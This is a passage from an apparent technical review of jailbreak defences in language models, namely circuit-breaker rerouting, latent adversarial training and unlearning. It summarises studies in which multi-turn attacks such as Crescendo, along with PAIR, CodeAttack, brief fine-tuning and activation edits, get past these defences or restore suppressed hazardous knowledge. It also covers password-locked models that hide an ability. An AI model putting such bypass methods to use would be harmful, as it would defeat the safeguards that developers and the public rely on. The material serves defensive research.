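The safest models had also lost most of their ability to follow instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B, LAT stopped nearly every jailbreak, but the model followed only 17.4% of the ordinary instructions on the test. Qwen kept almost all of its usefulness but gained the least safety. Assogba and colleagues found a similar trade-off across the defences they tested. This makes sense because many jailbreaks are elaborate instructions, which a model that ignores instructions will also ignore.

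LAT lowered Llama-3.1's MMLU score from 68.2 to 58.7, so its low utility on that model isn't just a result of the researchers judging fluency from replies to harmful prompts. But LAT did far less damage to Qwen, which shows that the method doesn't always cause such large losses.

Assogba and colleagues report that on Llama-3.1 their own runtime defence is about as safe as LAT and preserves much more utility, but the two settings for which they give exact figures don't show this. At the mild setting, it scored 74.1 for safety and 80.3 for utility. At the strongest, it scored 99.3 and 31.2, slightly worse than LAT on both. Any advantage must therefore lie at the settings in between.

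None of the 12 jailbreaks in this comparison was adapted to the model under attack. The researchers also ran PAIR, which rewrites its prompts in response to the model's replies, and the undefended Llama-3.1's safety score dropped from 67.5 to 17.3. Their detailed PAIR results cover the runtime defence and a similar method but not LAT, so LAT's safety score of 99.8 reflects only the fixed attacks.

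## What the activations look like when the defences fail

Rerouting should garble any answer whose activations resemble the harmful ones used in training. If a jailbreak gets a fluent harmful answer from a rerouted model, that answer's activations presumably differed from those in training. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference by studying Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its released Circuit Breakers version under the multi-turn attack Crescendo.

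The researchers chose ten harmful goals that neither model would fulfil when asked directly. An automated attacker then made 20 attempts at each goal, with up to ten turns per attempt. It succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the rerouted one. Zou and colleagues measured an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks on the rerouted model, while Li and colleagues' human red-teamers reached 51.7%. With at most 200 attempts on each model, a ten-point gap is about as large as chance could plausibly produce, so this test is weak evidence that rerouting helps against Crescendo.

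The researchers sometimes disagreed with the automated grader about what counted as a success, so they ran five attacks by hand and checked each result against written criteria. All five worked on both models, and the activation analysis is based on these five conversations.

### The same answer in different contexts

Bullwinkel and colleagues took the final harmful answer from each conversation, ran it through the model again after different preceding text, and recorded the activations at the answer's tokens. Because the answer's words stayed the same, any change in the activations had to come from the preceding text, which affects those tokens through attention. Comparing a harmful answer with a harmless one wouldn't have isolated this effect, because their words differ too.

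To interpret the activations, they trained a small neural network as a probe for each model, using 2,400 pairs of requests and answers from Circuit Breakers' circuit breaker training set and 2,400 from its retain set. They labelled every answer token from the circuit breaker set as harmful and every answer token from the retain set as benign. The probe for the rerouted model read layer 20, one of the two layers where the rerouting loss applies, while the probe for the original model read the last layer.

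On held-out data, the probes' accuracy was 0.999 for the rerouted model and 0.997 for the original. The paper describes a random split of individual tokens, so tokens from the same answer could appear in both the training and test data. That would make the test easier than one on new answers.

The researchers then varied how much of the conversation came before the final answer. When only the last message preceded the answer, the probes usually flagged a large share of the answer's tokens as harmful. Adding one earlier turn cut that share sharply in four of the five conversations, and adding more turns tended to lower it further. With the whole conversation included, the probes classified the harmful answers as mostly benign. When a direct harmful request replaced the conversation, the share flagged as harmful rose again.

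The researchers also tested which parts of the conversation mattered. When they put the whole history into a single user message, the readings hardly changed, so the effect seems to depend on what the earlier text contains rather than on who wrote it or how it is divided into turns. When they blocked the influence of the model's earlier answers, the share flagged as harmful rose in some conversations but changed little in others, where the user's messages probably mattered more.

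Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that multi-turn jailbreaks may succeed because no single message is openly harmful, so the activations stay in a region that both refusal training and rerouting treat as benign. On this account, the model has all the context it needs to write the harmful answer by the last turn, and nothing has triggered either defence.

The readings also became more benign with each turn in the original model, which has no circuit breakers, so rerouting didn't create the effect. The results suggest that training on single exchanges left an existing gap open, and they give no sign that training moved harmful activations somewhere new.

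### Three explanations for a benign reading

A probe could classify a harmful answer as benign because the model encodes the harm in directions that the defence never learned. The model might also not represent the harm at all in that context. Or the probe might be wrong because the conversation is unlike its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell how much their probes capture harmfulness rather than some other difference between the conversations and the training examples.

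The toy probe from the beginning of this report shows how these explanations differ. It scores activations along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and flags anything above 3.7. Suppose a harmful answer at the end of a long conversation produces (2, 1, 6). It scores 2.0, so the probe calls it benign. What this means depends on the activation that a harmless answer would produce after an equally long conversation:

| Explanation | Harmless answer after a long conversation | Its score | What distinguishes the harmful answer |
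|---|---|---|---|
| Harm encoded elsewhere | (2, 1, 1) | 2.0 | The third entry, which the probe ignores |
| Harm not registered | (2, 1, 6) | 2.0 | Nothing |
| Probe failure | (−1, −3, 6) | −3.0 | The old direction, with a lower threshold |

In the last row, the long conversation has shifted every activation by the same amount. Harmful answers still score 5 points higher than harmless ones, as they did in single exchanges, but both now fall below the threshold. A probe can fail more badly than this if it learned to detect something other than harm.

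The published comparison of five harmful conversations with single exchanges can't distinguish these cases, because it includes no harmless conversations of similar length. The two training sets also differ in more than harm. The retain set is largely ordinary chat, so an answer at the end of a natural-looking conversation might resemble the retain set for that reason alone.

### Whether the model registers the harm

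In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested whether jailbreaks work by making a model represent a prompt as less harmful. They used 26 kinds of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and seven chat models, none of which had Circuit Breakers or LAT. To find a harmfulness direction, they had a language model rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words, then subtracted the average end-of-prompt activation for the rewrites from the average for the originals. This pairing should make the direction depend less on phrasing than one built from unrelated prompts.

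In most of the models, successful jailbreaks made the activations at the end of the prompt less similar to the harmfulness direction. But the jailbreaks that lowered the similarity most weren't always more successful. One kind of jailbreak succeeded on about 96% of requests to Qwen1.5-14B even though it lowered the similarity comparatively little.

An intervention gave stronger evidence. For each kind of jailbreak, Ball and colleagues calculated the average change it made to the activations. They then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, including those of other kinds. They repeated the test after removing the harmfulness direction from the vector. If jailbreaks worked only by reducing registered harm, what was left of the vector should do no better than a random one. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that still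 succeeded:

| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harmfulness direction removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| MPT-7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |

Removing the harmfulness direction made the vector much less effective on three of these models but made almost no difference on MPT-7B. The vector still beat a random one on all four. Reduced harmfulness therefore seems to explain much of how these jailbreaks work in most of the models, though some other change seems to contribute too. The harmfulness direction may also partly represent refusal, since adding it made models refuse harmless questions. Ball and colleagues left out multi-turn attacks, which they say may work quite differently.

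A model's activations could fail to represent the harm in a prompt but still represent it while the model is answering. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B by extracting separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, first at the end of the prompt and then over the first 32 tokens of the answer.

The three attacks that Chua and colleagues studied had different effects. One that gives the model a persona left the harmfulness signal in the prompt intact but suppressed the refusal signal. PAIR suppressed the harmfulness signal in the prompt, but the signal returned strongly once the model began to answer. CodeAttack, which disguises requests as code, suppressed both signals in the prompt, and its answers produced only a moderate harmfulness signal. These results may overstate how well the harmfulness signal recovers, because they measured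 each attack at the point in the answer where the signal peaked.

The same paper used Circuit Breakers as a baseline, and the attacks' success rates fit this pattern. On Llama-3.1-8B, rerouting cut PAIR's success rate from 47.0% to 11.7%, but CodeAttack's only from 35.0% to 27.7%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, PAIR's rate fell from 74.8% to 51.5% and CodeAttack's from 41.7% to 39.2%. Rerouting acts on harmful activations, so it should work least well against the attack whose answers produce the least harmful-looking activations. Two attacks are too few to establish this, and Chua and colleagues measured the signals in models without circuit breakers.

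It is therefore plausible that the model fails to register harm under some attacks, but jailbreaks don't generally work this way. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured activations in the answer, where the harmfulness signal returned under PAIR. If the model didn't register the harm under Crescendo, that attack would have to suppress the signal for much longer than PAIR does.

### Directions learned from whole conversations

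In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) challenge the idea that multi-turn attacks hide harm. They ran the Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming attacks on three models from different developers. They extracted one harmfulness direction from single requests and another from the final turns of whole conversations, then tested both on new goals.

They measured each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so in the toy example of probe failure, the old probe's AUROC could still be high even though it would flag nothing after a long conversation.

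The direction derived from whole conversations separated harmful from harmless examples increasingly well as the attacks progressed, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack. It worked best with the full history. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that the attacks don't succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm. They found that harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with the directions that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones, so a model could represent harm without refusing.

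This counts against the explanation that the model's activations don't represent harm in long conversations. However, the harmful conversations came from attack programs and the harmless ones were ordinary dialogues, so a direction that separates them could partly detect the style of the attack. Consistent with this, the directions from different attacks had low to moderate cosine similarity, and each generally worked best on the attack it came from. The harm may also become easier to detect in later turns because the attacker's messages become more explicit.

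Husieva and Alvarez read activations at the end of the user's message, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues read them throughout the model's answer. This difference may explain why putting the conversation into one message generally weakened the signal in the first study but made almost no difference in the second. Neither of the larger model comparisons, by Husieva and Alvarez or by Chua and colleagues, examined the activations of a rerouted model.

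In Lu and colleagues' experiment with rerouted models, adding harmful multi-turn conversations to the circuit breaker set made Crescendo much less successful. The activations probably differed between those conversations and harmless ones, since otherwise the training could hardly have blocked the attack without also disrupting ordinary chat. The distinction it learned was rough, because false refusals increased, but the original training seems to have missed directions that were available to it. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., ICLR 2026) linked failures of both Circuit Breakers and LAT to obfuscated activations.

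### How probes fail on unfamiliar data

A probe's near-perfect accuracy on familiar data is weak evidence that it will work on other data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts in seven models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but only 0% to 30.5% accurate on HarmBench, which they hadn't seen. These tests used single prompts, so multi-turn conversation didn't cause the failures.

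The researchers then tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe correctly classified only about 21% of these prompts from two datasets as harmless. After GPT-4o had also rephrased them, accuracy rose to at least 96%. The probe had evidently learned to classify a certain style of instruction as harmful. Probes also flagged as harmful 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain words that sound dangerous. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on data similar to the training data.

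Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the answer's words the same in every context, so dangerous vocabulary in the answer can't explain why the readings changed. The style of the preceding text could, because a direct request resembles the short requests in the circuit breaker set, while a long, meandering conversation doesn't. But the probes usually flagged many tokens when only the last message preceded the answer, even though that message wasn't openly harmful, which counts against a purely stylistic explanation. That context is still a single exchange, though, as in the training data.

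A more varied training set can make probes more reliable. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), from the security company Zenity, used 13 datasets and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for HarmBench was 0.81, much better than the accuracies of 29.0% and 7.5% that Wang and colleagues found for the same model and benchmark. Part of the difference probably comes from the extra training data, and part may come from the measure. Accuracy on a set of only harmful prompts falls to zero if every score drops below the threshold, even when harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones.

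The same experiment showed that a probe's performance depends on the text around a request. When David and Fomin added a short instruction to classify the request and read the activations after it, the AUROC for HarmBench rose to 0.91. Across the datasets, an instruction to sort requests into "A" and "B" worked about as well on average as one that named the classes "malicious" and "benign", so David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself. Their result shows that information can be present in a model but hard to read at a particular point.

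Long inputs can also cause problems for probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes training probes on long inputs as a difficult engineering problem, and reports that a new design called MultiMax generalises to them better than probes that average over all tokens. We should therefore expect probes trained on single exchanges to make mistakes on long conversations, regardless of what the model represents.

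### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing data would be harmless conversations that match the Crescendo ones in length, topic and style. For example, a conversation about the history of a weapon could end with a harmful answer in one version and a harmless answer in the other. Researchers could then run the existing probes on both. If the probes scored the harmful answers higher than the harmless ones but still below the threshold, the problem would be a shift in the activations, and a new threshold might fix it. If both kinds of answer got the same scores, the probes would be missing the harm, and researchers would need to find out whether the activations represented it at all.

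Researchers could check whether the model represents the harm by training a new probe on some of the matched conversations and testing it on kinds of attack absent from its training data. If the probe worked, that would show that the activations distinguish harmful answers in this context, so the model represents the harm in some form. Failure would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the probe might have the wrong form, as in the Othello case.

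To check whether the model uses the information that a successful probe finds, researchers would have to change the rerouted model's activations along the new direction. If strengthening the signal during a Crescendo conversation made the model refuse or produce garbled text, and a random change of the same size didn't, the defence would be able to respond to the harm, but the signal would normally be too weak to trigger it. If strengthening the signal had no effect, the new direction might carry information that neither refusal nor rerouting uses.

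Researchers could also check the rerouting without a probe, by comparing the original and rerouted models' activations as Zou and colleagues did. If their cosine similarity stayed high throughout a successful Crescendo answer, the rerouting never triggered. If it fell and the answer was still fluent and harmful, the model would be producing that answer from activations that satisfy the rerouting loss. That would be much stronger evidence of hiding than a benign probe reading.

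*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish a damaged representation of harm from an intact one that the model doesn't act on. The distinction matters because a damaged representation calls for more or better safety data, while an intact one calls for a stronger connection between the representation and refusal. The paper tried to separate the two cases with a probe transferred from other data, but withdrew the result because the probe wasn't reliable enough.

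On the current evidence, the least likely explanation for Crescendo's success is that the model doesn't represent the harm at all. Directions learned from conversations can separate harmful attacks from harmless dialogue, and rerouting blocks more of the attacks when its training includes conversations. It is harder to tell whether the harm is encoded in directions that the defence missed or the probe misreads long conversations. Both could be true, since the probes and the defence learned from the same examples and may miss the same things. But the probe's errors alone can't explain the jailbreaks, because the probe only reads activations and didn't affect the harmful answers that the rerouted model wrote.

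### Refusal after latent adversarial training

The closest study of activations in LAT-trained models is about refusal. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with perturbed input embeddings, and one trained with LAT at the fourth layer. It uses Casper and colleagues' untargeted LAT, so its results may not apply to the targeted version that Sheshadri and colleagues tested against jailbreaks.

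The researchers paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and subtracted the activations in each pair. They then used singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. For example, if there were only four differences, (4, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 2), their squared lengths would add up to 40. The first direction would account for 32 of this, or 80%, and the second for the other 20%.

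The first two components accounted for about 74% of the variance in the LAT model (54% and 20%), compared with 49% and 5% in the original model and 44% and 5% in the model trained with perturbed embeddings. Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, which would make it harder to erase. Instead, LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, mostly by strengthening the second component.

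They then erased each model's refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues had done, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. They also tried directions taken from the other models. The table gives the remaining refusals in per cent:

| Model | Its own direction | The original model's direction | The LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
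| Perturbed embeddings | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

Abbas and colleagues describe the LAT model as notably worse than the original at resisting the removal of its own refusal direction. But the 3.5-point difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7–20.1% for LAT and 16.9–23.9% for the original). The safer conclusion is that LAT didn't make refusal any harder to erase, whereas training with perturbed embeddings did, at least when the direction removed was that model's own.

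The LAT model's direction was clearly the most effective across models. Erasing it from the original model left about half as many refusals as erasing the original's own direction. The LAT model may therefore represent refusal more cleanly, so that an average over 100 pairs captures it with less noise. This could help the model refuse more consistently under ordinary attacks but also give a better target to attackers who can change activations.

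These components may represent more than refusal, because the harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets and so also differed in topic and style. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly what the directions mean. The study covers one small model, LAT at one layer and one way of removing refusal.

It also leaves open what LAT does to harmful content. The researchers measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and then counted refusals. That count doesn't show whether a model that stopped refusing gave a competent harmful answer, a useless one or nonsense. If the answers were competent, LAT would have left the harmful ability in place behind a refusal that an attacker can remove. If they were consistently worse than the original model's answers after the same intervention, LAT might have damaged the ability itself.

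## Tests of whether harmful capabilities are removed or hidden

Rerouting training can reach a loss of 0 on every harmful example without removing any information from the model. To find out what a trained model has kept, researchers try to restore its harmful capabilities.

### What a rerouting loss of zero guarantees

Suppose an activation has two numbers and training changes every harmful activation by the rule

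(x, y) → (y, −x)

This turns each activation by 90 degrees, so (3, 4) becomes (4, −3) and (1, 2) becomes (2, −1). The products of the matching old and new entries add up to xy − yx = 0, so each new activation is orthogonal to its old value and the rerouting loss is 0. But the rule (x, y) → (−y, x) reverses the turn, so no information is lost. The same method works on a list of 4,096 numbers if we split it into pairs and turn each pair.

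A probe could read the rotated activations just as well if it were rotated too. For example, a probe with direction (0.6, 0.8) gives the old activation (3, 4) a score of 5, and rotating the probe to (0.8, −0.6) gives the new activation (4, −3) the same score. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes circuit breaking as an attempt to erase all linearly encoded information about harmful examples. The loss may encourage this erasure but doesn't require it, since the rotation satisfies the loss without erasing anything.

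The information survives, but a later layer that reads only along the old direction gets no signal from it. The ability is therefore blocked unless some later layer has learned to read the new direction, in which case the model could write the same harmful answer as before with a rerouting loss of 0.

The rotation is an example of what the loss permits, not a finding about trained models. A real model would have to rotate harmful activations while leaving harmless ones alone, because of the retain loss. A rotation also preserves length, whereas Zou and colleagues often saw rerouted activations grow much longer, so their training probably did something more complicated than a rotation.

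### Removal and the recovery test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal for a single fact. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 instead, and that developers trained a model on that world's documents and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds:

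I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights after the original training, and U is the unlearning method. I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. The definition only makes sense for facts that a model couldn't guess from its other knowledge.

Researchers can't directly check whether a harmful capability has been removed from a large model or only hidden, so they use a recovery test, in which they train the defended model a little more and see whether the capability returns. Learning a subject from scratch takes a lot of text, so if a few training steps restore the capability, the weights probably still contained it, as they did in Jain and colleagues' small models.

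Most of these tests come from research on unlearning and use WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that stands in for knowledge useful to someone making a biological weapon. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Researchers often report the share of the gap that retraining closes:

Share closed = (score after retraining − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

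### Relearning after latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to two unlearning methods on the open model Zephyr-7B: RMU, the forerunner of rerouting, and gradient ascent, which trains the model to assign the hazardous text a lower probability. They then briefly retrained each model on two examples of the unlearned material. On average, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap without LAT and 59.9% with it.

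The scores behind these averages make LAT's advantage look a little different. In the gradient ascent experiments, the original model scored 62.5% on WMDP-Bio.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37.4 | 63.0 | 25.6 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 26.9 | 55.4 | 28.5 |

The LAT model regained slightly more points but still finished lower because it started lower. With RMU, scores on a similar set of cybersecurity questions rose by 6.6 points both with and without LAT. In these cases, LAT seems to have done more to suppress the knowledge initially than to slow its return. This still helps because an attacker who does the same amount of retraining ends up with a worse model. But retraining on two examples can close more than half of the gap, so most of the knowledge was probably never removed.

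LAT did better in a test that involved no retraining. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the Harry Potter books, then scored how familiar the model still seemed with them. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the familiarity score was 0.575 for the original model, 0.116 after unlearning alone and 0.039 after unlearning with LAT. This test measures how easily prompts can elicit the knowledge, so a low score doesn't show that it is gone from the weights.

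### What RMU left behind

When RMU appeared in 2024, it seemed to resist both jailbreaks and probes. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested it with attacks tailored to unlearning in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. For comparison, they tested negative preference optimization (NPO), another unlearning method, and a model they had trained with DPO to refuse questions on the hazardous topics. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy in per cent. The unprotected model scored 64.4%.

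| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Text added to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Brief fine-tuning | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Changes to activations only | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

Altering the RMU model's activations restored all of its lost accuracy without changing any weights, so the weights almost certainly still held the knowledge. Fine-tuning the model on ten examples that didn't cover the hazardous topics raised its accuracy to 61.6%. RMU was less resistant than refusal training to every attack in the table. NPO was the most resistant, but it lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it by only one point.

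Łucki and colleagues also tried to read the answers from the activations after each layer. On the RMU model, this method never scored above 31.8%, which on its own would have suggested that the knowledge was gone. But a probe can find only what the model has computed for a given prompt, and the weights may hold knowledge that the defence keeps out of the activations. Negative probe results are therefore weak evidence of removal, even when the probe works well.

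Unlike rerouting, RMU sends all hazardous activations towards one point, which may make it unusually easy to undo with a few directions. These results therefore don't show how well rerouting would do in the same tests.

### Rerouting under the same kind of test

Che and colleagues tested rerouting directly. They used eight methods, including rerouting and RMU with LAT, to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology. They then attacked the results with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. Each attack had to work across many questions, so it couldn't succeed just by forcing one particular answer. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for some of the methods, in per cent, and conversation quality on MT-Bench, out of 10:

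| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Rerouting was the best of the eight methods by Che and colleagues' overall score, which rewards forgetting and penalises lost usefulness. The prompt attacks barely affected it, but tampering closed about 91% of the gap (40 of 44 points). Fine-tuning was generally the most effective kind of tampering, and within 16 training steps it undid the methods that had kept the model useful.

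The attacks recovered some suppressed knowledge from all eight methods. They recovered the least from TAR, which trains a model while simulating attempts to fine-tune it. But the TAR model could hardly hold a conversation, so its resistance has little practical use.

RMU with LAT ended up with more hazardous knowledge than plain RMU, the reverse of Sheshadri and colleagues' result. The comparison isn't clean, because Che and colleagues picked the version of each model with the best overall score, and the LAT version they picked had forgotten less to begin with. Still, the result suggests that LAT's benefit against relearning depends on how developers apply it.

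Che and colleagues also attacked nine ready-made chat models, including the released Circuit Breakers and LAT models, this time measuring compliance with harmful requests. Every safety-trained model was vulnerable to tampering, and fine-tuning on at most 64 examples was among the most effective attacks. All the models in both experiments came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so other model families may behave differently.

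### Whether the test itself teaches the answers

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, June 2025) argues that a recovery test can add new information to a model and then count it as recovered. Two of the researchers who made this criticism had worked on Che and colleagues' study.

Suppose a model's score falls from 65% to 30% after unlearning, then rises to 50% after retraining. The model has regained 57% of the lost points, but some of that gain may be new learning rather than recovered knowledge. We can't tell how much without giving the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge. If that model's score rises from 30% to 45%, new learning could account for 15 of the 20 points the first model gained.

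Feng and colleagues showed that retraining a model on some questions can raise its accuracy on others even when it has no hidden knowledge to recover and the two sets of questions appear to be independent. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 fictional authors from an existing unlearning benchmark. Phi-1.5 was released before the benchmark existed, so it had never seen these authors. Fine-tuning it on some of the questions still significantly raised its accuracy on the held-out ones, so it must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written.

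They made a similar argument about prompts. Łucki and colleagues added 100 tokens to their prompts, from a vocabulary of about 32,000, and these could carry up to 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Specifying the correct options for 55% of roughly 1,300 four-way questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so the added text could in principle have contained the answers.

This shows only that the text had room for the answers. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on just six questions, so it's hard to see how it could have acquired the answers to hundreds of others, except perhaps from the original model they used as a guide. Feng and colleagues tested whether answers could pass from a guide model into a text prefix. They trained a small Llama model on the whole WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted, then used it to optimise a prefix. When they gave the prefix to the ordinary version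 of the model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

The prefix may have supplied some answers or made the model better at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so a model can raise its score a lot without learning any biology. This model hadn't unlearned anything, so the increase didn't come from undoing unlearning.

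Scores also depend on the answer format. With text of the kind Łucki and colleagues used, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues checked only which letter it assigned the highest probability, but 26.3% when it had to write out an answer. Scores after fine-tuning differed in a similar way, especially for NPO. A model that can pick the right letter but can't explain anything is much less useful to an attacker, so a multiple-choice score may exaggerate how much of a dangerous ability has returned.

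Feng and colleagues argue that many tests of unlearning can't show whether it works, though they don't claim that it does. They recommend that evaluators limit and disclose how much information an attack could add, and test models in the formats people will use.

### Controls for new information

Deeb and Roger had already designed a test that addresses much of this objection. They split the unlearned facts into two groups that reveal almost nothing about each other, retrain the model on one group, and test it on the other. If the groups really are independent and the model regains facts it didn't see during retraining, it must have kept them.

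Deeb and Roger tested RMU, training on wrong answers, and a version of gradient ascent, mainly on Llama-3-8B. They gave the unlearned and original models the same retraining, then defined recovery as the unlearned model's accuracy on the second group of facts divided by the original model's. Any multiple-choice skill that the retraining teaches should therefore help both models. For knowledge from the model's original training, such as the years of historical events, every method that preserved general ability allowed at least 88% recovery.

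To check for leakage, Deeb and Roger also invented names and birth years and tested a model that had never seen them. After retraining on four-fifths of the birthdays, the model scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above chance. The birthday questions are therefore unlikely to have the problem Feng and colleagues found in the questions about fictional authors. Some leakage is still possible in the other datasets, where Deeb and Roger could only choose facts that seemed independent.

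The test doesn't always find hidden knowledge. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, recovery was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, which is about what guessing would produce. Those two methods may therefore have removed the birthdays. But developers worry about knowledge from the original training, which is probably harder to remove than knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning.

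O'Brien and colleagues provide the most direct control for Circuit Breakers. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with the hazardous biology filtered out. They then applied circuit breaking, with and without LAT, to a model trained on ordinary data and compared the results with the filtered models, which had never learned the hazardous biology.

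Circuit breaking, with or without LAT, quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the hazardous topics. The same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores, so the articles taught neither the biology nor a useful trick for answering the questions. The knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken models must therefore have been there before. This comparison is much stronger evidence than a recovery test on a defended model alone.

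The filtered models also show how a model behaves when a capability is really absent. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, over ten times as much as defences added after training can withstand. By comparison, only 16 steps undid rerouting in Che and colleagues' experiment, though the models and training settings were different.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information given in the prompt, and circuit breaking helps with this. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, but filtered models with circuit breaking did badly. Circuit breaking therefore seems to disrupt how a model processes the topic, whether the information comes from its weights or from the prompt. This fits blocking the capability better than removing it. None of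 the defences worked when the researchers both retrained the models and gave them the passages.

### An ability that most recovery attempts missed

Recovery tests can also make the opposite error and miss an ability the model still has. The August 2026 study *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* shows this with password-locked models, which answer questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. The questions were mostly school science, so the locked ability was harmless, but the researchers knew the model had it.

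The researchers password-locked a small Qwen model and then applied rerouting to its activations on prompts without the password. With the password, its accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of the level before rerouting. Removing the rerouting adapter, a small set of added weights, restored the ordinary password-locked model. The ability was therefore intact, and the researchers describe it as "gated, not destroyed".

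They then tried to recover the ability without the password. Their main method, grafting, sets selected activations to the values they have when the model answers honestly. Grafting recovered 99% of the lost accuracy when the model had only the password lock. After rerouting, it lowered accuracy further, for a recovery of −11%. Fine-tuning also fully unlocked the model that had only the password lock, but after rerouting, neither fine-tuning nor the other standard methods recovered more than 19%.

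The researchers also tried to approximately undo the rotation by fitting a fixed mathematical map from the rerouted activations back to the unlocked ones. The map reduced the reconstruction error to 0.14, and to 0.01 along the direction that controlled the lock, but it recovered at most 2% of the lost accuracy. If rerouting were only a fixed rotation, a map this accurate should have recovered much more.

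They attribute this to rerouting acting again in later layers each time the model runs, which disrupts the repaired activations too. That's plausible, since the adapter covers many layers, but the remaining error may also have contained something the model needed. The researchers limit their claim to the fixed changes they tested and note that attacks tailored to each input do break Circuit Breakers.

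On another team's released model with the same two layers of protection, grafting recovered 89% of the lost accuracy when the researchers looked only at the model's preferred answer letter. But much of the model's text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers. As in Feng and colleagues' experiments, looking only at the letter greatly overstated what an attacker would get.

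It isn't clear why fine-tuning did so little here when it undid rerouting so easily for Che and colleagues. The studies used different models, tasks and retraining data. Someone who saw only the failed attempts might have wrongly concluded that rerouting had erased the ability.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test has the same limit, because retraining on some facts might not uncover the others if a defence hid each fact in a different part of the model. Recovering an ability with good controls shows that it was present, but failing to recover it doesn't show that it was removed, since the attempts so far may not have been enough.

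### From forgotten facts to blocked behaviour

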